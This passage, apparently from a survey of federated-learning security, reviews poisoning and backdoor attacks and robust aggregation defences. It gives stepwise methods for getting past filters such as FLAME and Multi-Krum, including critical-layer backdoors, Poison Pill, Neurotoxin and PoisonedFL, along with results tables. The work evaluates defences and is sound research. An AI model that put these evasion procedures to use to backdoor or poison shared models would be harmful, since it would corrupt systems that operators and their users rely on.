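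Filters with strong mathematical guarantees limit how far malicious clients can shift the average, but they require a lot of computation for large models. They use the covariance matrix of the parameters, which has about 2.8 trillion entries for a network with 1,663,370 parameters. In practice, servers can split the parameters into blocks and filter each one separately. HiDRA, the attack in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023), exploits this by shifting the average in every block at once.

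Splitting weakens the guarantee because the errors add up. Suppose the filter guarantees that attackers can shift the average by at most $b$, however many parameters there are. If the server applies it separately to $B$ blocks, attackers can shift each block by up to $b$. The blocks are at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras the total shift can reach

$$\sqrt{b^2 + b^2 + \dots + b^2} = b\sqrt{B}$$

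With blocks of 1,000 parameters, the network above has 1,664 blocks, and the possible shift is 41 times as large as the original guarantee allows.

A filter that examined the whole update would have a good chance of catching this attack. The same clients make all the small shifts, so the shifts produce 1,664 times as much variance along their combined direction as in a single block. Filtering block by block discards this information. The HiDRA paper shows, by analysis and in experiments, that the total shift comes close to the theoretical maximum and harms the model.

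The server could remove a client from every block if it looks suspicious in many of them. That would help only if the attack leaves a trace in each block. Choosing new random blocks every round, after the clients have submitted, would make it harder to tailor a shift to each block. But a shift spread evenly over all the parameters would still be small in every block, so random blocks alone are probably not enough.

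### GShield

GShield learns what honest updates look like before any attack begins. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GSHIELD*, assume that the first 5 to 15 rounds contain no malicious clients. In these rounds, the server compares the clients' last-layer gradients by cosine similarity, splits the clients into two groups and keeps the denser one. It records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that group's similarity scores. Later, it accepts a client with score $s$ only if

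$$\frac{|s - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

for a chosen limit $z$.

They tested it with 50 clients on non-IID data. Between 5% and 25% of the clients were malicious and relabelled one class as another. The measure was the share of that class which the model still recognised. With five safe rounds and 25% malicious clients, the results were:

| Dataset | FLAME | GShield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 0.2% | 76.8% |
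| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.0% | 92.3% |
| EMNIST digits | 87.3% | 97.9% |

GShield did better on all four datasets, though the paper overstates the gain in places. Its claimed improvement of about 412% on Fashion-MNIST at this share of malicious clients is impossible given the paper's own figures. The paper also omits results for plain averaging, so readers can't calculate GShield's margin over it.

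None of these attackers adapted to GShield. Sameera and colleagues leave adaptive and colluding attackers, backdoors and model replacement to future work. The check reduces each client to a single similarity score, so an adaptive attacker could blend an update until its score falls within the accepted range. This should be easier than satisfying FLAME's comparisons with every other client. A malicious client that joins during the safe rounds could also distort $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the rest of training. Sameera and colleagues suggest updating the profile during training, which would keep it current but might let attackers shift it gradually.

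### EnCAgg

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did face an attack designed against it. It assumes that the server knows at least two clients to be honest. The server reduces every update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the updates vary most. A clustering algorithm then links points that lie within a radius of one another. The server sets this radius from the distances between known honest clients, and keeps the group that contains the two clients that define it.

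Linking neighbours in this way lets attackers build a chain of malicious updates, each just close enough to the next, as in the seven-client example. EnCAgg therefore also drops any member of the group that is more than three radii from every known honest client. To avoid losing unusual honest clients, it generates artificial points around the edge of the group to bridge the gap to them, then clusters again. The server then averages the remaining clients' original updates.

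With 20 clients on CIFAR10, the accuracy was:

| Aggregation rule | No attack | *A Little Is Enough*, 10% malicious | *A Little Is Enough*, 60% malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| FLGuardian (clusters layer by layer) | 81.4% | 80.4% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

Each malicious client decided in every round whether to attack or behave honestly, so the actual share of malicious updates was often below 60%.

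In the adaptive test, the attacker knew EnCAgg's procedure and saw the honest updates. It started from an honest update and added a change in directions that the filter's two-dimensional representation leaves out, so that the update looked normal in that representation but still affected the average. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%. Zhang and colleagues don't name the dataset for this test, but of the datasets they used, only the handwritten digits allow accuracies this high.

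Plain averaging scored 73.1% under the same attack at 60%, but another attack in the paper lowered its score to 12.7% on digits, about 82 points below EnCAgg.

The known honest clients may account for much of EnCAgg's accuracy. A server that averaged only their updates would be immune to any attack by the others, and EnCAgg does this when it can't identify an honest group. Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurate this fallback is on its own. Krum, which uses a single client's update per round, reached 73.5% accuracy on CIFAR10 without an attack. Averaging a few honest clients' updates would presumably do at least as well, in which case EnCAgg's filtering adds at most about seven points over using the known clients alone.

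The adaptive attack also did not test decoys. A large hidden change shared by many malicious clients creates variance and eventually becomes one of the two main directions, where the filter can detect it. This limits the attack in the same way as the calculation for DnC. But the server computes those directions from all the submitted updates, so some malicious clients could send extreme updates that take up both directions and leave the other malicious clients better hidden. An evaluator should test this before relying on the 82 points. A server could respond by removing extreme updates before it chooses the directions, or by also checking each update's full distance from the known honest clients.

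## Attacks confined to a few layers or parameters

Trust scores, norm bounds and most filters reduce an update to a few numbers that cover all its parameters. But a neural network relies on some parameters more than others, so an attacker can leave most of an update honest and confine the attack to a small part of it. This barely changes those numbers.

### What a score over the whole update misses

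Take an honest update $\Delta$ of length 1, and suppose that one part of it, such as a single layer, holds a share $p$ of the squared length. The attacker replaces that part with another of equal length at right angles to it and sends the result, $\Delta'$. The length is still 1. The untouched part contributes $1-p$ to the dot product and the new part contributes nothing, so

$$\cos(\Delta', \Delta) = 1-p, \qquad \|\Delta' - \Delta\| = \sqrt{2p}$$

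| Share $p$ of the squared length | Cosine with the honest update | Distance from it | Cosine if the attacker reverses the part instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

At $p = 0.05$ the cosine is 0.95, but a server that compared only the replaced part would get 0. Under FLTrust, an honest client's trust score of 0.4 would drop only to 0.38 if the client's agreement with the reference is spread evenly over the parameters.

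Concentrating the attack lets the attacker put all of the allowed deviation into the parameters that matter most for the attack. It doesn't increase the total deviation allowed. A cosine similarity of 0.95 allows a perpendicular component of 0.31 times the update's norm, however that component is spread across the parameters.

The calculation depends on the part's share of the update's length, which can differ a lot from its share of the parameters. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, tested an older method that overwrites a narrow path through the network with a small subnetwork trained to recognise the trigger. The method changed only about 3% of the parameters, but by large amounts. On IID CIFAR10, its attack success rate was 98% with plain averaging, 3% with Multi-Krum and 4% with FLAME.

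### Finding the layers that carry a backdoor

Zhuang and colleagues found that a few layers often carry nearly all of a backdoor. In one five-layer network, copying a single layer from a poisoned model into a clean one was enough to transfer the backdoor. Copying all the other layers instead was not. A malicious client can find such layers with its own data:

1. It trains the shared model on clean data, then trains a copy of the result further on poisoned data.
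2. It replaces one layer of the poisoned model at a time with the clean version, measures how far the attack success rate falls, and ranks the layers by this drop.
3. It copies layers from the poisoned model into the clean one in that order, until the clean model reaches 95% of the poisoned model's success rate.

The copied layers are the "backdoor-critical" ones. For a pixel-pattern trigger, they made up about 9% of the layers in ResNet18, a common image classifier, and always included the last layer. For triggers produced by a generative network, they made up 41%.

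To avoid detection, the malicious client starts from the average of several clean models that the compromised clients trained, and replaces only the critical layers with those from the poisoned model. It then simulates the server's check and replaces fewer layers until the result passes.

In the main tests, 10 of 100 clients were malicious, and each round had ten participants, exactly one of them malicious. These are the average attack success rates for ResNet18 on CIFAR10:

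| Defence | Ordinary poisoned data, IID | Critical layers only, IID | Critical layers only, non-IID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 70% | 95% | 89% |
| FLTrust | 67% | 57% | 72% |
| FLAME | 3% | 89% | 90% |
| Multi-Krum | 3% | 95% | 90% |
| FLDetector | 4% | 98% | 87% |
| FLARE (compares the models' internal representations) | 4% | 88% | 54% |
| Robust Learning Rate | 66% | 72% | 82% |

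FLAME and Multi-Krum did very well against ordinary poisoning, but under the layer attack their margins on IID data were 6 points and zero, respectively. FLTrust kept a margin of 38 points in the same setting, but its results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points on IID data and 29 on non-IID data. On VGG19, a larger network, its margin on IID data was only 8 points.

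Robust Learning Rate uses the signs of clients' updates instead of the distances between them. If too few clients agree on whether a parameter should rise or fall, the server reverses the combined update to that parameter. On a small network for Fashion-MNIST, this stopped the layer attack completely. Zhuang and colleagues responded by reversing the critical layers' changes in advance, so that the server's reversal restored them. This raised the success rate to 41% on IID data and 66% on non-IID data. On the larger networks, the normal version worked and the reversed version failed, because the server left most of the relevant signs unchanged.

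The filters accepted malicious updates more often than honest ones. On IID data, Multi-Krum accepted 94% of malicious updates and 34% of honest ones, while FLAME accepted 99% and 59% respectively. This makes sense because an average of several clean models lies closer to the centre of the honest group than most single models do.

A control experiment shows that poisoned updates can pass the filter without planting the backdoor. When the attacker poisoned the same number of randomly chosen non-critical layers, FLAME accepted 98.5% of the updates, but the backdoor's success rate on VGG19 was 3%, compared with 84% when the attacker poisoned the critical layers. On ResNet18, the random choice still reached 46%, so the exact layers matter less there.

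Zhuang and colleagues also tried the older approach of penalising the distance between the attacker's whole model and the shared model. At its best setting, this had a 94% success rate against FLAME, slightly higher than the layer attack's, but only 3% against Multi-Krum. The layer attack, which poisons only the critical layers, worked against both defences.

On non-IID data the attack still worked against FLAME and Multi-Krum with a malicious share of 2%, or one malicious update every five rounds, but it failed at 1%. It also failed against Multi-Krum when the data were extremely non-IID, though the model was already of little use in that case, with ordinary accuracy below 40%.

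### Poison Pill

*Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to untargeted attacks, again for stealth. It improves existing attacks such as sign-flipping and Min-Max, which normally change every parameter.

The attacker chooses a thin subnetwork, the "pill", with one neuron or channel in each layer except the last two, which have one per class. The search starts at a random point in the first layer and adds the neurons with the largest total connection weights from those already chosen. The attacker then runs an existing attack, keeps only its changes to the pill, and inserts these into the average of the malicious clients' clean updates. The attacker also pushes the connections between the pill and the rest of the network towards zero, so that honest parameters interfere less with the pill.

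Next, the attacker alternately shrinks the pill's changes and enlarges the honest ones until the update's cosine similarity to the estimated honest average matches the highest among the malicious clients' clean updates. The attacker then rescales the whole update so that its distance from that average falls within the range of the clean updates' distances.

By a rough count from the layer sizes in the paper, the pill for the Fashion-MNIST network has about 280 of the network's 140,000 weights, or 0.2%. To isolate the pill, the attacker also pushes about 15,000 other connections towards zero, so the attack changes about 11% of the weights.

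On CIFAR10, with 30 clients and a malicious share of 20%, the test errors were:

| Aggregation rule | No attack, IID | Worst of four original attacks, IID | The same attacks with Poison Pill, IID | Worst with Poison Pill, non-IID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.70–0.85 | 0.89 |
| FLTrust | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.86 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.90 |
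| FLDetector | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.90 |
| FLAME | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54–0.87 | 0.87 |
| Median | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.67–0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bulyan | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.65–0.77 | 0.77 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.68 |
| DnC | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.58 |

On IID data, plain averaging's worst error was 0.89, from ordinary sign-flipping. In their own worst cases, FLTrust and Multi-Krum did no better than this, while FLAME did better by 2 percentage points, the trimmed mean by 20 and DnC by 35. Guo and colleagues say their method gets past DnC, but it raised DnC's error only modestly, from 0.44 to 0.54. DnC's spectral filter probably did well because six clients made similar changes to the same few parameters, which creates a lot of variance in one direction.

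FLTrust failed because the malicious updates were at least as closely aligned with the server's reference update as the honest ones were, so they received at least as much weight.

The CIFAR10 result depends on the network, a simplified version of AlexNet that gets almost half the images wrong even without an attack. With VGG-11, where the clean error was about 0.33, the worst error on IID data was 0.90 for plain averaging, 0.58 for FLTrust, 0.55 for FLAME and 0.43 for DnC, so all three defences beat plain averaging by more than 30 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also tried six ways of updating the pill during training and reported the most effective, which slightly favours the attacker.

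The malicious share matters even more for FLTrust. On IID Fashion-MNIST with 50 clients, Poison Pill raised FLTrust's error from 0.11 to as much as 0.58 when 20% of clients were malicious. At 10%, the error stayed between 0.12 and 0.14, about 82 points below the 0.96 that plain averaging reached under ordinary sign-flipping. When the share fell in steps from 20% to 5% during training, FLTrust's final error was about 0.10. The median was more vulnerable, and its error was as high as 0.36 at a 10% share.

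### Avoiding the parameters that honest clients change

The earlier Neurotoxin attack (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) was designed to make a backdoor last longer after the attacker stops taking part, rather than to make it harder to detect. A small number of parameters account for most of an aggregate update's length. The attacker finds the parameters that changed most in the shared model's last update and trains the backdoor without changing them, so honest clients overwrite less of it each round.

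Neurotoxin is sparse in an unusual sense. The attacker avoids a few parameters, typically the top 1%, and may change all the others.

Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves before its accuracy falls below 50%. They trained a word-prediction model on Reddit comments, with a norm bound as tight as possible without harming ordinary training:

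| Setting | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three-word trigger, 10 clients per round | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger, 10 clients per round | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger, 10 clients per round | 32 | 122 |
| Three-word trigger, 100 clients per round | 56 | 154 |

The gain is greatest for the single common word, which honest clients would otherwise quickly relearn. In the last row, the attacker sent only 150 of about 300,000 updates.

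Adding a little noise to the shared model shortened the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, and that of the ordinary attack's backdoor from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the noise affects Neurotoxin more because honest clients barely change the parameters it uses. Neurotoxin doesn't help an attacker whose backdoor never enters the model, for example because a filter rejects the update.

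Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, designed the focused-flip attack to be persistent and stealthy. The attacker scores each parameter by its value times its most recent change and selects the 1% in each layer that seem least important to the main task. The attacker then flips the signs of these weights wherever this makes the network respond more strongly to the trigger. A round of ordinary training links that response to the attacker's chosen label and brings the update closer to the honest ones. The attacker also optimises the trigger itself.

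The sign flips seem to contribute less than the attack's name suggests. After 100 rounds on CIFAR10, against a defence that adds noise, training alone gave an attack success rate of 84.5%, flipping raised it to 85.6%, and optimising the trigger raised it to 98.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, the rates were 65.5%, 67.5% and 99.9%. Flipping helped more early on, raising the Tiny-ImageNet rate from 51% to 71% at 50 rounds.

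Fang and Chen tested the attack with 20 clients on non-IID data. Bulyan, set to expect up to four malicious clients, held out against two:

| Malicious clients out of 20 | Success rate / accuracy, CIFAR10 | Success rate / accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% / 66% | 10% / 26% |
| 4 | 61% / 63% | 93% / 26% |
| 6 | 81% / 61% | 100% / 23% |
| 8 | 89% / 57% | 100% / 19% |

Bulyan therefore failed even though the share of malicious clients was within the limit it is designed to tolerate. Clipping the model and adding noise could also stop the attack, but the noise required reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by nearly half.

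### Fitting every layer into the honest range

A more recent attack changes every layer but limits each one separately. Yang, Yan and colleagues, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, aim for stealth without weakening the backdoor as much as the critical-layer attack can. After each pass over the data, the malicious client compares the length of its update in layer $l$ with the shared model's last change in that layer, $\Delta_g^{l}$, and multiplies its own by

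$$S_l = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\|\Delta_g^{l}\|}{\|\Delta^{l}\|}\right)$$

Suppose the shared model last moved by 1.0 in one layer and 0.2 in another, and the malicious update has lengths 4.0 and 0.2 in those layers. A cap on the whole update would shrink both parts to about a quarter of their length, leaving 0.05 in the second layer. The layer-wise cap shrinks the first part to 1.0 and keeps the second at 0.2.

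This difference affects the backdoor's success rate much more than how often the malicious updates are accepted. With VGG19 on CIFAR10, FLAME accepted them 90% of the time under either cap, but the backdoor's success rate was 46% with the whole-model cap and 97% with the layer-wise cap.

These are the average success rates for ResNet18 on non-IID CIFAR10, with one malicious client among ten in every round:

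| Defence | Ordinary poisoned data | Critical layers only | Layer-wise cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| FLTrust | 89% | 95% | 92% |
| FLAME | 7% | 90% | 98% |
| Multi-Krum | 4% | 92% | 97% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4% | 93% | 98% |
| DnC | 4% | 94% | 97% |

None of these defences had a margin of more than about 3 points. On CIFAR100, the critical-layer attack reached only 62% with plain averaging, while the layer-wise cap reached 97%. This supports Yang and colleagues' argument that poisoning only a few layers has a drawback for the attacker.

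DnC failed here, although it succeeded against Poison Pill. Poison Pill's six clients made similar changes, whereas a single update of ordinary length, at right angles to the others, adds no more variance than an honest one. DnC's result against Poison Pill is therefore not evidence that it stops backdoors.

The cap also makes the malicious update unusually short. Ten honest updates of length 1 that are at right angles to one another have an average with a length of only 0.32, and the capped update is about that long. Multi-Krum therefore treats it as central, much as Krum did with CHAMP's short updates. It is less clear why the cap helps against FLAME. Shrinking an update doesn't change its direction, yet even the whole-model cap raised FLAME's acceptance rate on ResNet18 from 1% to 89%. The server in this test may have compared whole models rather than updates, but capping after every pass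 also changes what the client learns, which could explain the result instead.

The attack remained effective when the malicious client took part in only every fifth round. Yang and colleagues report that the critical-layer attack lost nearly all its effect at that rate, especially on CIFAR100. Zhuang and colleagues, however, had found that it still worked on CIFAR10.

### Checking layer by layer

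The obvious reply to a concentrated attack is to score each layer separately, since the replaced part in the cosine calculation would then get a score of 0. Zhuang and colleagues tested this by running Multi-Krum on each layer. The attack success rates on CIFAR10 were:

| Network and data | Multi-Krum on the whole model | Multi-Krum on each layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, IID | 95% | 87% |
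| VGG19, IID | 94% | 95% |
| ResNet18, non-IID | 90% | 52% |
| VGG19, non-IID | 76% | 64% |

The layer-wise check easily detected the malicious last layer, but the earlier, critical convolutional layers looked almost normal and carried enough of the backdoor into the shared model for the attack to succeed. In a separate experiment, the success rate stayed high even when the attacker left out 60% of the critical layers. Compared with whole-model Multi-Krum under the same attack, the layer-wise check reduced accuracy on non-IID data by about 3 points for ResNet18 and not at all for VGG19.

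An attacker who expected layer-wise checks would probably do even better. The layer-wise cap already limits each layer's length, and AutoAdapt nearly satisfied 28 constraints on the cosine and Euclidean distances of seven layers.

More checks also produce more false alarms. Zhuang and colleagues count 62 layers in ResNet18. If an honest client has a 99% chance of passing the test on each layer, and the tests are independent, it passes all 62 only 54% of the time. To accept 99% of honest clients, the server would have to loosen each test until 99.98% of them pass it. Real layers aren't independent, so the actual false-alarm rate is probably lower. Non-IID data makes the problem worse, especially in the last layer, where differences between clients' classes show up most clearly. Pixel-pattern backdoors also tend to sit in the last layer.

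Adding another score over the whole update doesn't solve the problem either. Guo and colleagues extended FLTrust by dividing each client's cosine by its distance from the reference update. With Poison Pill, one attack still raised the error on Fashion-MNIST to 0.63, slightly more than the 0.58 for the original FLTrust. This isn't surprising, since Poison Pill adjusts both quantities. Guo and colleagues think checking every parameter separately would take too many resources in real systems.

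### Updating only the largest entries

The server can instead limit which parameters change at all. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, combine a norm bound with sparse aggregation. The server averages the clipped updates and adds the result to a memory $W$. It then changes only the $k$ parameters with the largest entries in $W$, and removes those entries from the memory:

$$W \leftarrow W + \bar\Delta, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\text{top}_k(W), \qquad W \leftarrow W - \text{top}_k(W)$$

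If an attack targets parameters that few honest clients change much, those parameters should rarely reach the top $k$, and the norm bound stops the attacker from forcing them there with huge values. The server needs only the aggregate for this step, so the method could in principle work with secure aggregation if clients proved that their updates were within the bound.

Panda and colleagues tested it on very non-IID data, where each client had images from only one class. In the CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST tests, 2% of 100,000 simulated clients were malicious. The attackers all sent the same update, which trained the model to mislabel 500 chosen images. The attack worked on this share of the chosen images:

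| Defence | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Fashion-MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm bound only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean with a norm bound | 45% | 81% | 100% |
| Bulyan with a norm bound | 36% | 82% | 100% |
| SparseFed | 5% | 23% | 2% |

These are large margins, but SparseFed lowers accuracy more than the paper's summary suggests. Panda and colleagues write that it lowers test accuracy by no more than 1%. In their own comparison without attackers, accuracy is 90.0% with plain averaging, 88.0% with a norm bound, 87.0% with SparseFed at $k = 50{,}000$ and 79.8% at $k = 1{,}000$. They used $k = 1{,}000$ for the three datasets in the table, so the strong protection seems to come with a loss of about 10 points.

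On non-IID data, the top-$k$ rule probably disadvantages clients with rare data. Changes shared by many clients reach the top $k$ quickly, while a change that matters only to clients with rare data stays in the memory until it has grown large enough. The memory also helps an attacker who pushes the same parameter slightly each round. A push of 0.01 per round adds up to 0.5 after 50 rounds, so the server may only delay the attack.

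This may partly explain why SparseFed weakened Neurotoxin without stopping it completely. In principle the defence suits that attack well, since the server changes the parameters with the largest entries and Neurotoxin avoids those that changed most in the previous round. But Zhang and colleagues found that Neurotoxin's backdoors still lasted longer than ordinary ones.

The paper's formal guarantee doesn't settle how much protection remains. It bounds the distance between the poisoned and clean models by

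$$\Lambda\,(1 + 2kc)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho + 2\gamma)$$

when $2k$ is smaller than the number of parameters. Here $\Lambda$ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, $c$ measures how strongly the gradients react to a change in the model, $\rho$ is the amount of poison per round and $\gamma$ limits what the server leaves out. Reducing $k$ shrinks the middle factor, but it can also increase $\gamma$. With $k = 1{,}000$, the paper's example value of $c = 0.25$ and $\Lambda = 10$, the middle factor alone is about $10^{27}$. A bound this loose says nothing about whether a backdoor survives.

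Panda and colleagues also designed an attacker who knows exactly which parameters will be in the top $k$. But Zhuang, Guo and Yang and their colleagues did not run their attacks against SparseFed, which may defend poorly against a concentrated attack. With ten classes, ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, of which 5,120 are weights in the last layer. If that layer holds 5% of an update's squared length, its entries are on average about ten times as large as the rest. They would have a good chance of reaching the top $k$, so an evaluator should test SparseFed against the critical-layer attack before relying on the defence.

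### Pruning

Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor after it has entered the shared model. Fang and Chen tested a method in which each client ranks the filters in the last convolutional layer by how active they are on its own data. The server averages the rankings, removes the filters that appear inactive, and every few rounds also sets extreme weights to zero. The pruning relies on the backdoor using filters that clean images leave inactive.

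The focused-flip attack got past this defence on both CIFAR10 and Tiny-ImageNet. This may be partly because it flips about 1% of the weights in every layer, while the server prunes filters in only one layer. Neurotoxin and the distributed backdoor attack also got past the defence on CIFAR10. On Tiny-ImageNet their backdoors soon faded, but Fang and Chen attribute this to honest updates overpowering the malicious ones.

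Pruning also caused sudden drops in accuracy in some rounds, because the server had zeroed large weights that the main task needed. Non-IID data makes such mistakes more likely. A filter that recognises a rare class is inactive on most clients' images, so in the averaged ranking it can look like a filter that serves a backdoor. Malicious clients also submit rankings, and can rank the filters their backdoor uses as highly active.

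## Attackers who do not know which defence they face

If an operator keeps its defence secret, most of the attacks described so far would be less effective, because they build the update around a known check. But the rule may leak, so secrecy shouldn't count towards how robust a defence is judged to be. Defence-agnostic attacks, which are designed without knowledge of the rule, show how much protection secrecy gives while the rule remains unknown.

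Some of these attacks follow a fixed formula that is meant to work against any defence. *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max and Min-Sum, for example, keep the malicious update within the spread of the honest ones. Other attackers watch how the shared model changes and adjust their next update to match.

### What the shared model gives away

The server has to send the shared model to its clients, who can learn a lot about the defence from it. Suppose a round has 100 clients, the model has 100,000 parameters and the honest updates together move it by a length of 1. A malicious client sends an update of length 1 in a random direction. If the server averages it in, the update moves the model by 0.01 in that direction, whereas honest training moves it by only about $1/\sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 0.003$. One round is nearly enough for the client to tell whether the server accepted the update, and a few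 rounds are enough. The client can also find a norm bound by sending longer and longer updates, because their effect stops growing above the bound.

Lesaignoux and colleagues' filter hides which clients it rejected, but not the effect on the model. The server could hide that effect with noise, but masking the client's 0.01 would require noise of about 0.01 on every parameter, and the noise vector would be three times as long as the honest movement.

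A server benefits more from secrets it renews each round than from keeping its defence rule secret. If the server draws random groups of clients or random subsets of parameters after the clients have submitted their updates, an attacker who learns one round's draw still knows nothing about the next.

Attackers can succeed without knowing which aggregation rule the server uses. Yang and colleagues design a separate attack for each rule, but their attackers who knew neither the rule nor the honest updates still planted backdoors despite the FLAME defence.

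### MPAF

In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) assume an attacker who runs fake clients in phone emulators, several to a machine. These clients have no training data, do not know the aggregation rule or the server's learning rate, and see only the shared models. Mozaffari and colleagues place this attack among the simplest and least resource-intensive.

The attacker picks a base model $w'$ with random parameters, which does little better than guessing. Every fake client then sends

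$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

with a large factor $\lambda$, so that each round pulls the shared model towards the base model. Cao and Gong also tried sending random noise and sending the reverse of the shared model's last change. Neither did much against robust rules such as the trimmed mean. They suspected that the pushes went in different directions from round to round and cancelled out. With 10% fake clients, MPAF lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy on a dataset of purchases by 32%, although the server knew how many fake clients there were.

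An update scaled up this much is easy to spot, so the attack's success depends on what the server does with it. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, by Xie, Fang and Gong, tested MPAF on CIFAR10 with $\lambda$ set to one million. The error rose from 0.35 to 0.90 under a norm bound and from 0.35 to 0.68 under the trimmed mean. The error did not rise under Multi-Krum, FLTrust or FLAME, which can reject an update or give it no weight. The norm bound performed worst because it clips overlong updates instead of rejecting them.

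### PoisonedFL

MPAF's pull also weakens over time. It pulls the global model towards a fixed base model, so the pull on a parameter reverses once that parameter has passed its value in the base model. Xie and colleagues measured how many signs in the malicious updates flipped from one round to the next when a model was trained on handwritten digits with a trimmed mean as the defence. Under MPAF, more than 35% flipped every round. Under the attack of Fang and colleagues, about 10% flipped at first, and the attack did serious damage for roughly 1,000 rounds. The share then rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

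If the sign of the push on a parameter flips independently with a probability of 0.4 per round, 1,500 pushes of equal size typically move the parameter only as far as about 47 pushes in one direction would, or 3% of what steady pushing would achieve.

Xie and colleagues' own attack, PoisonedFL, therefore aims in a direction instead of at a point. It also uses fake clients that know only the shared models, and it works like this:

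1. Before the attack, the attacker draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for every parameter. This sign vector $s$ never changes.
2. Each round, the attacker estimates the relative sizes of the honest changes. It scales its last malicious update to the length of the shared model's last change, subtracts it from that change, and keeps the absolute values. Scaled to length 1, these give a vector $v$.
3. Every fake client sends the same update, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

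$$\Delta' = c\,\|w_t - w_{t-1}\|\;\,v \odot s$$

4. The attacker checks whether the model has moved along $s$ over the last 50 rounds. If it hasn't, the server has probably been filtering the updates out, so the attacker reduces $c$ by 30%.

For example, suppose $s = (1, -1)$, the shared model last moved by (0.8, 0.6), and the last malicious update, scaled to the same length, was (0.6, −0.8). The difference is (0.2, 1.4), so $v$ is about (0.14, 0.99). With $c = 8$, the starting value, the next update is about (1.1, −7.9). The attacker makes the larger change to the second parameter, which honest clients seem to be changing most.

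The check in step 4 is very sensitive. Because the signs are random, honest training alone would match about half of them. In a model with 100,000 parameters, 50.4% matching signs are enough to reject chance at the 1% level that Xie and colleagues use. The attacker therefore reduces $c$ only when almost none of the attack gets through the defence, and never below 0.5.

Pushing the model a short distance in a random direction is harmless, but the pushes add up and the distance grows, as also happens under a norm bound. On the purchase data with Multi-Krum, PoisonedFL moved the model 254 units from its starting point, while the seven other attacks moved it 17 to 25 units.

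The main experiments had 1,200 honest and 240 fake clients, of whom the server sampled 10% per round. Training lasted 6,000 rounds for digits and 10,000 for CIFAR10. The table gives the test error without an attack and then under PoisonedFL:

| Aggregation rule | Handwritten digits | Purchases | CIFAR10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.34 → 0.90 |
| Norm bound | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.08 → 0.71 | 0.35 → 0.90 |
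| Median | 0.05 → 0.86 | 0.17 → 0.71 | 0.34 → 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.02 → 0.89 | 0.08 → 0.54 | 0.35 → 0.90 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.02 → 0.75 | 0.11 → 0.74 | 0.35 → 0.90 |
| FLTrust | 0.03 → 0.89 | 0.21 → 0.67 | 0.35 → 0.89 |
| FLAME | 0.03 → 0.89 | 0.12 → 0.28 | 0.38 → 0.80 |
| FLDetector | 0.05 → 0.90 | 0.17 → 0.99 | 0.34 → 0.90 |
| FLCert (majority vote of ten models, each from its own group of clients) | 0.03 → 0.88 | 0.18 → 0.44 | 0.38 → 0.90 |

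Almost no defence withstood attack on digits and CIFAR10, though Multi-Krum and FLAME did on CIFAR10 with 5% fake clients. On purchases, FLAME kept a margin of 71 points and FLCert one of 56, so "breaks" overstates the result for that dataset.

PoisonedFL usually did more damage than older attacks in which the attacker could see every honest update. This is strong evidence against relying on secrecy, although the comparison slightly favours PoisonedFL because none of the older attacks was designed for FLTrust or FLAME.

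Adjusting the length of the malicious updates matters only against some rules. A version of the attack that always sent very large updates did about as well against the norm bound, the median and the trimmed mean, but much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which discard whole updates.

### Why a later test found so much less damage

Mouri and colleagues reran PoisonedFL in 2026 and got very different results. On digits with 20% fake clients, plain averaging lost 84 points of accuracy, but the trimmed mean lost only 14, FLTrust 7, Multi-Krum 5 and FLAME 4. They say PoisonedFL is sensitive to its settings and does poorly in cross-silo systems. In their simulation of 10,000 clients on purchases, the trimmed mean lost 62 points and Multi-Krum 41, but FLTrust and FLAME still lost only about 4 each.

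The length of training is probably at least as important. Mouri and colleagues trained for 275 rounds on digits, compared with 6,000 in the original. PoisonedFL measures its success over periods of 50 rounds, and 275 rounds contain only five full periods.

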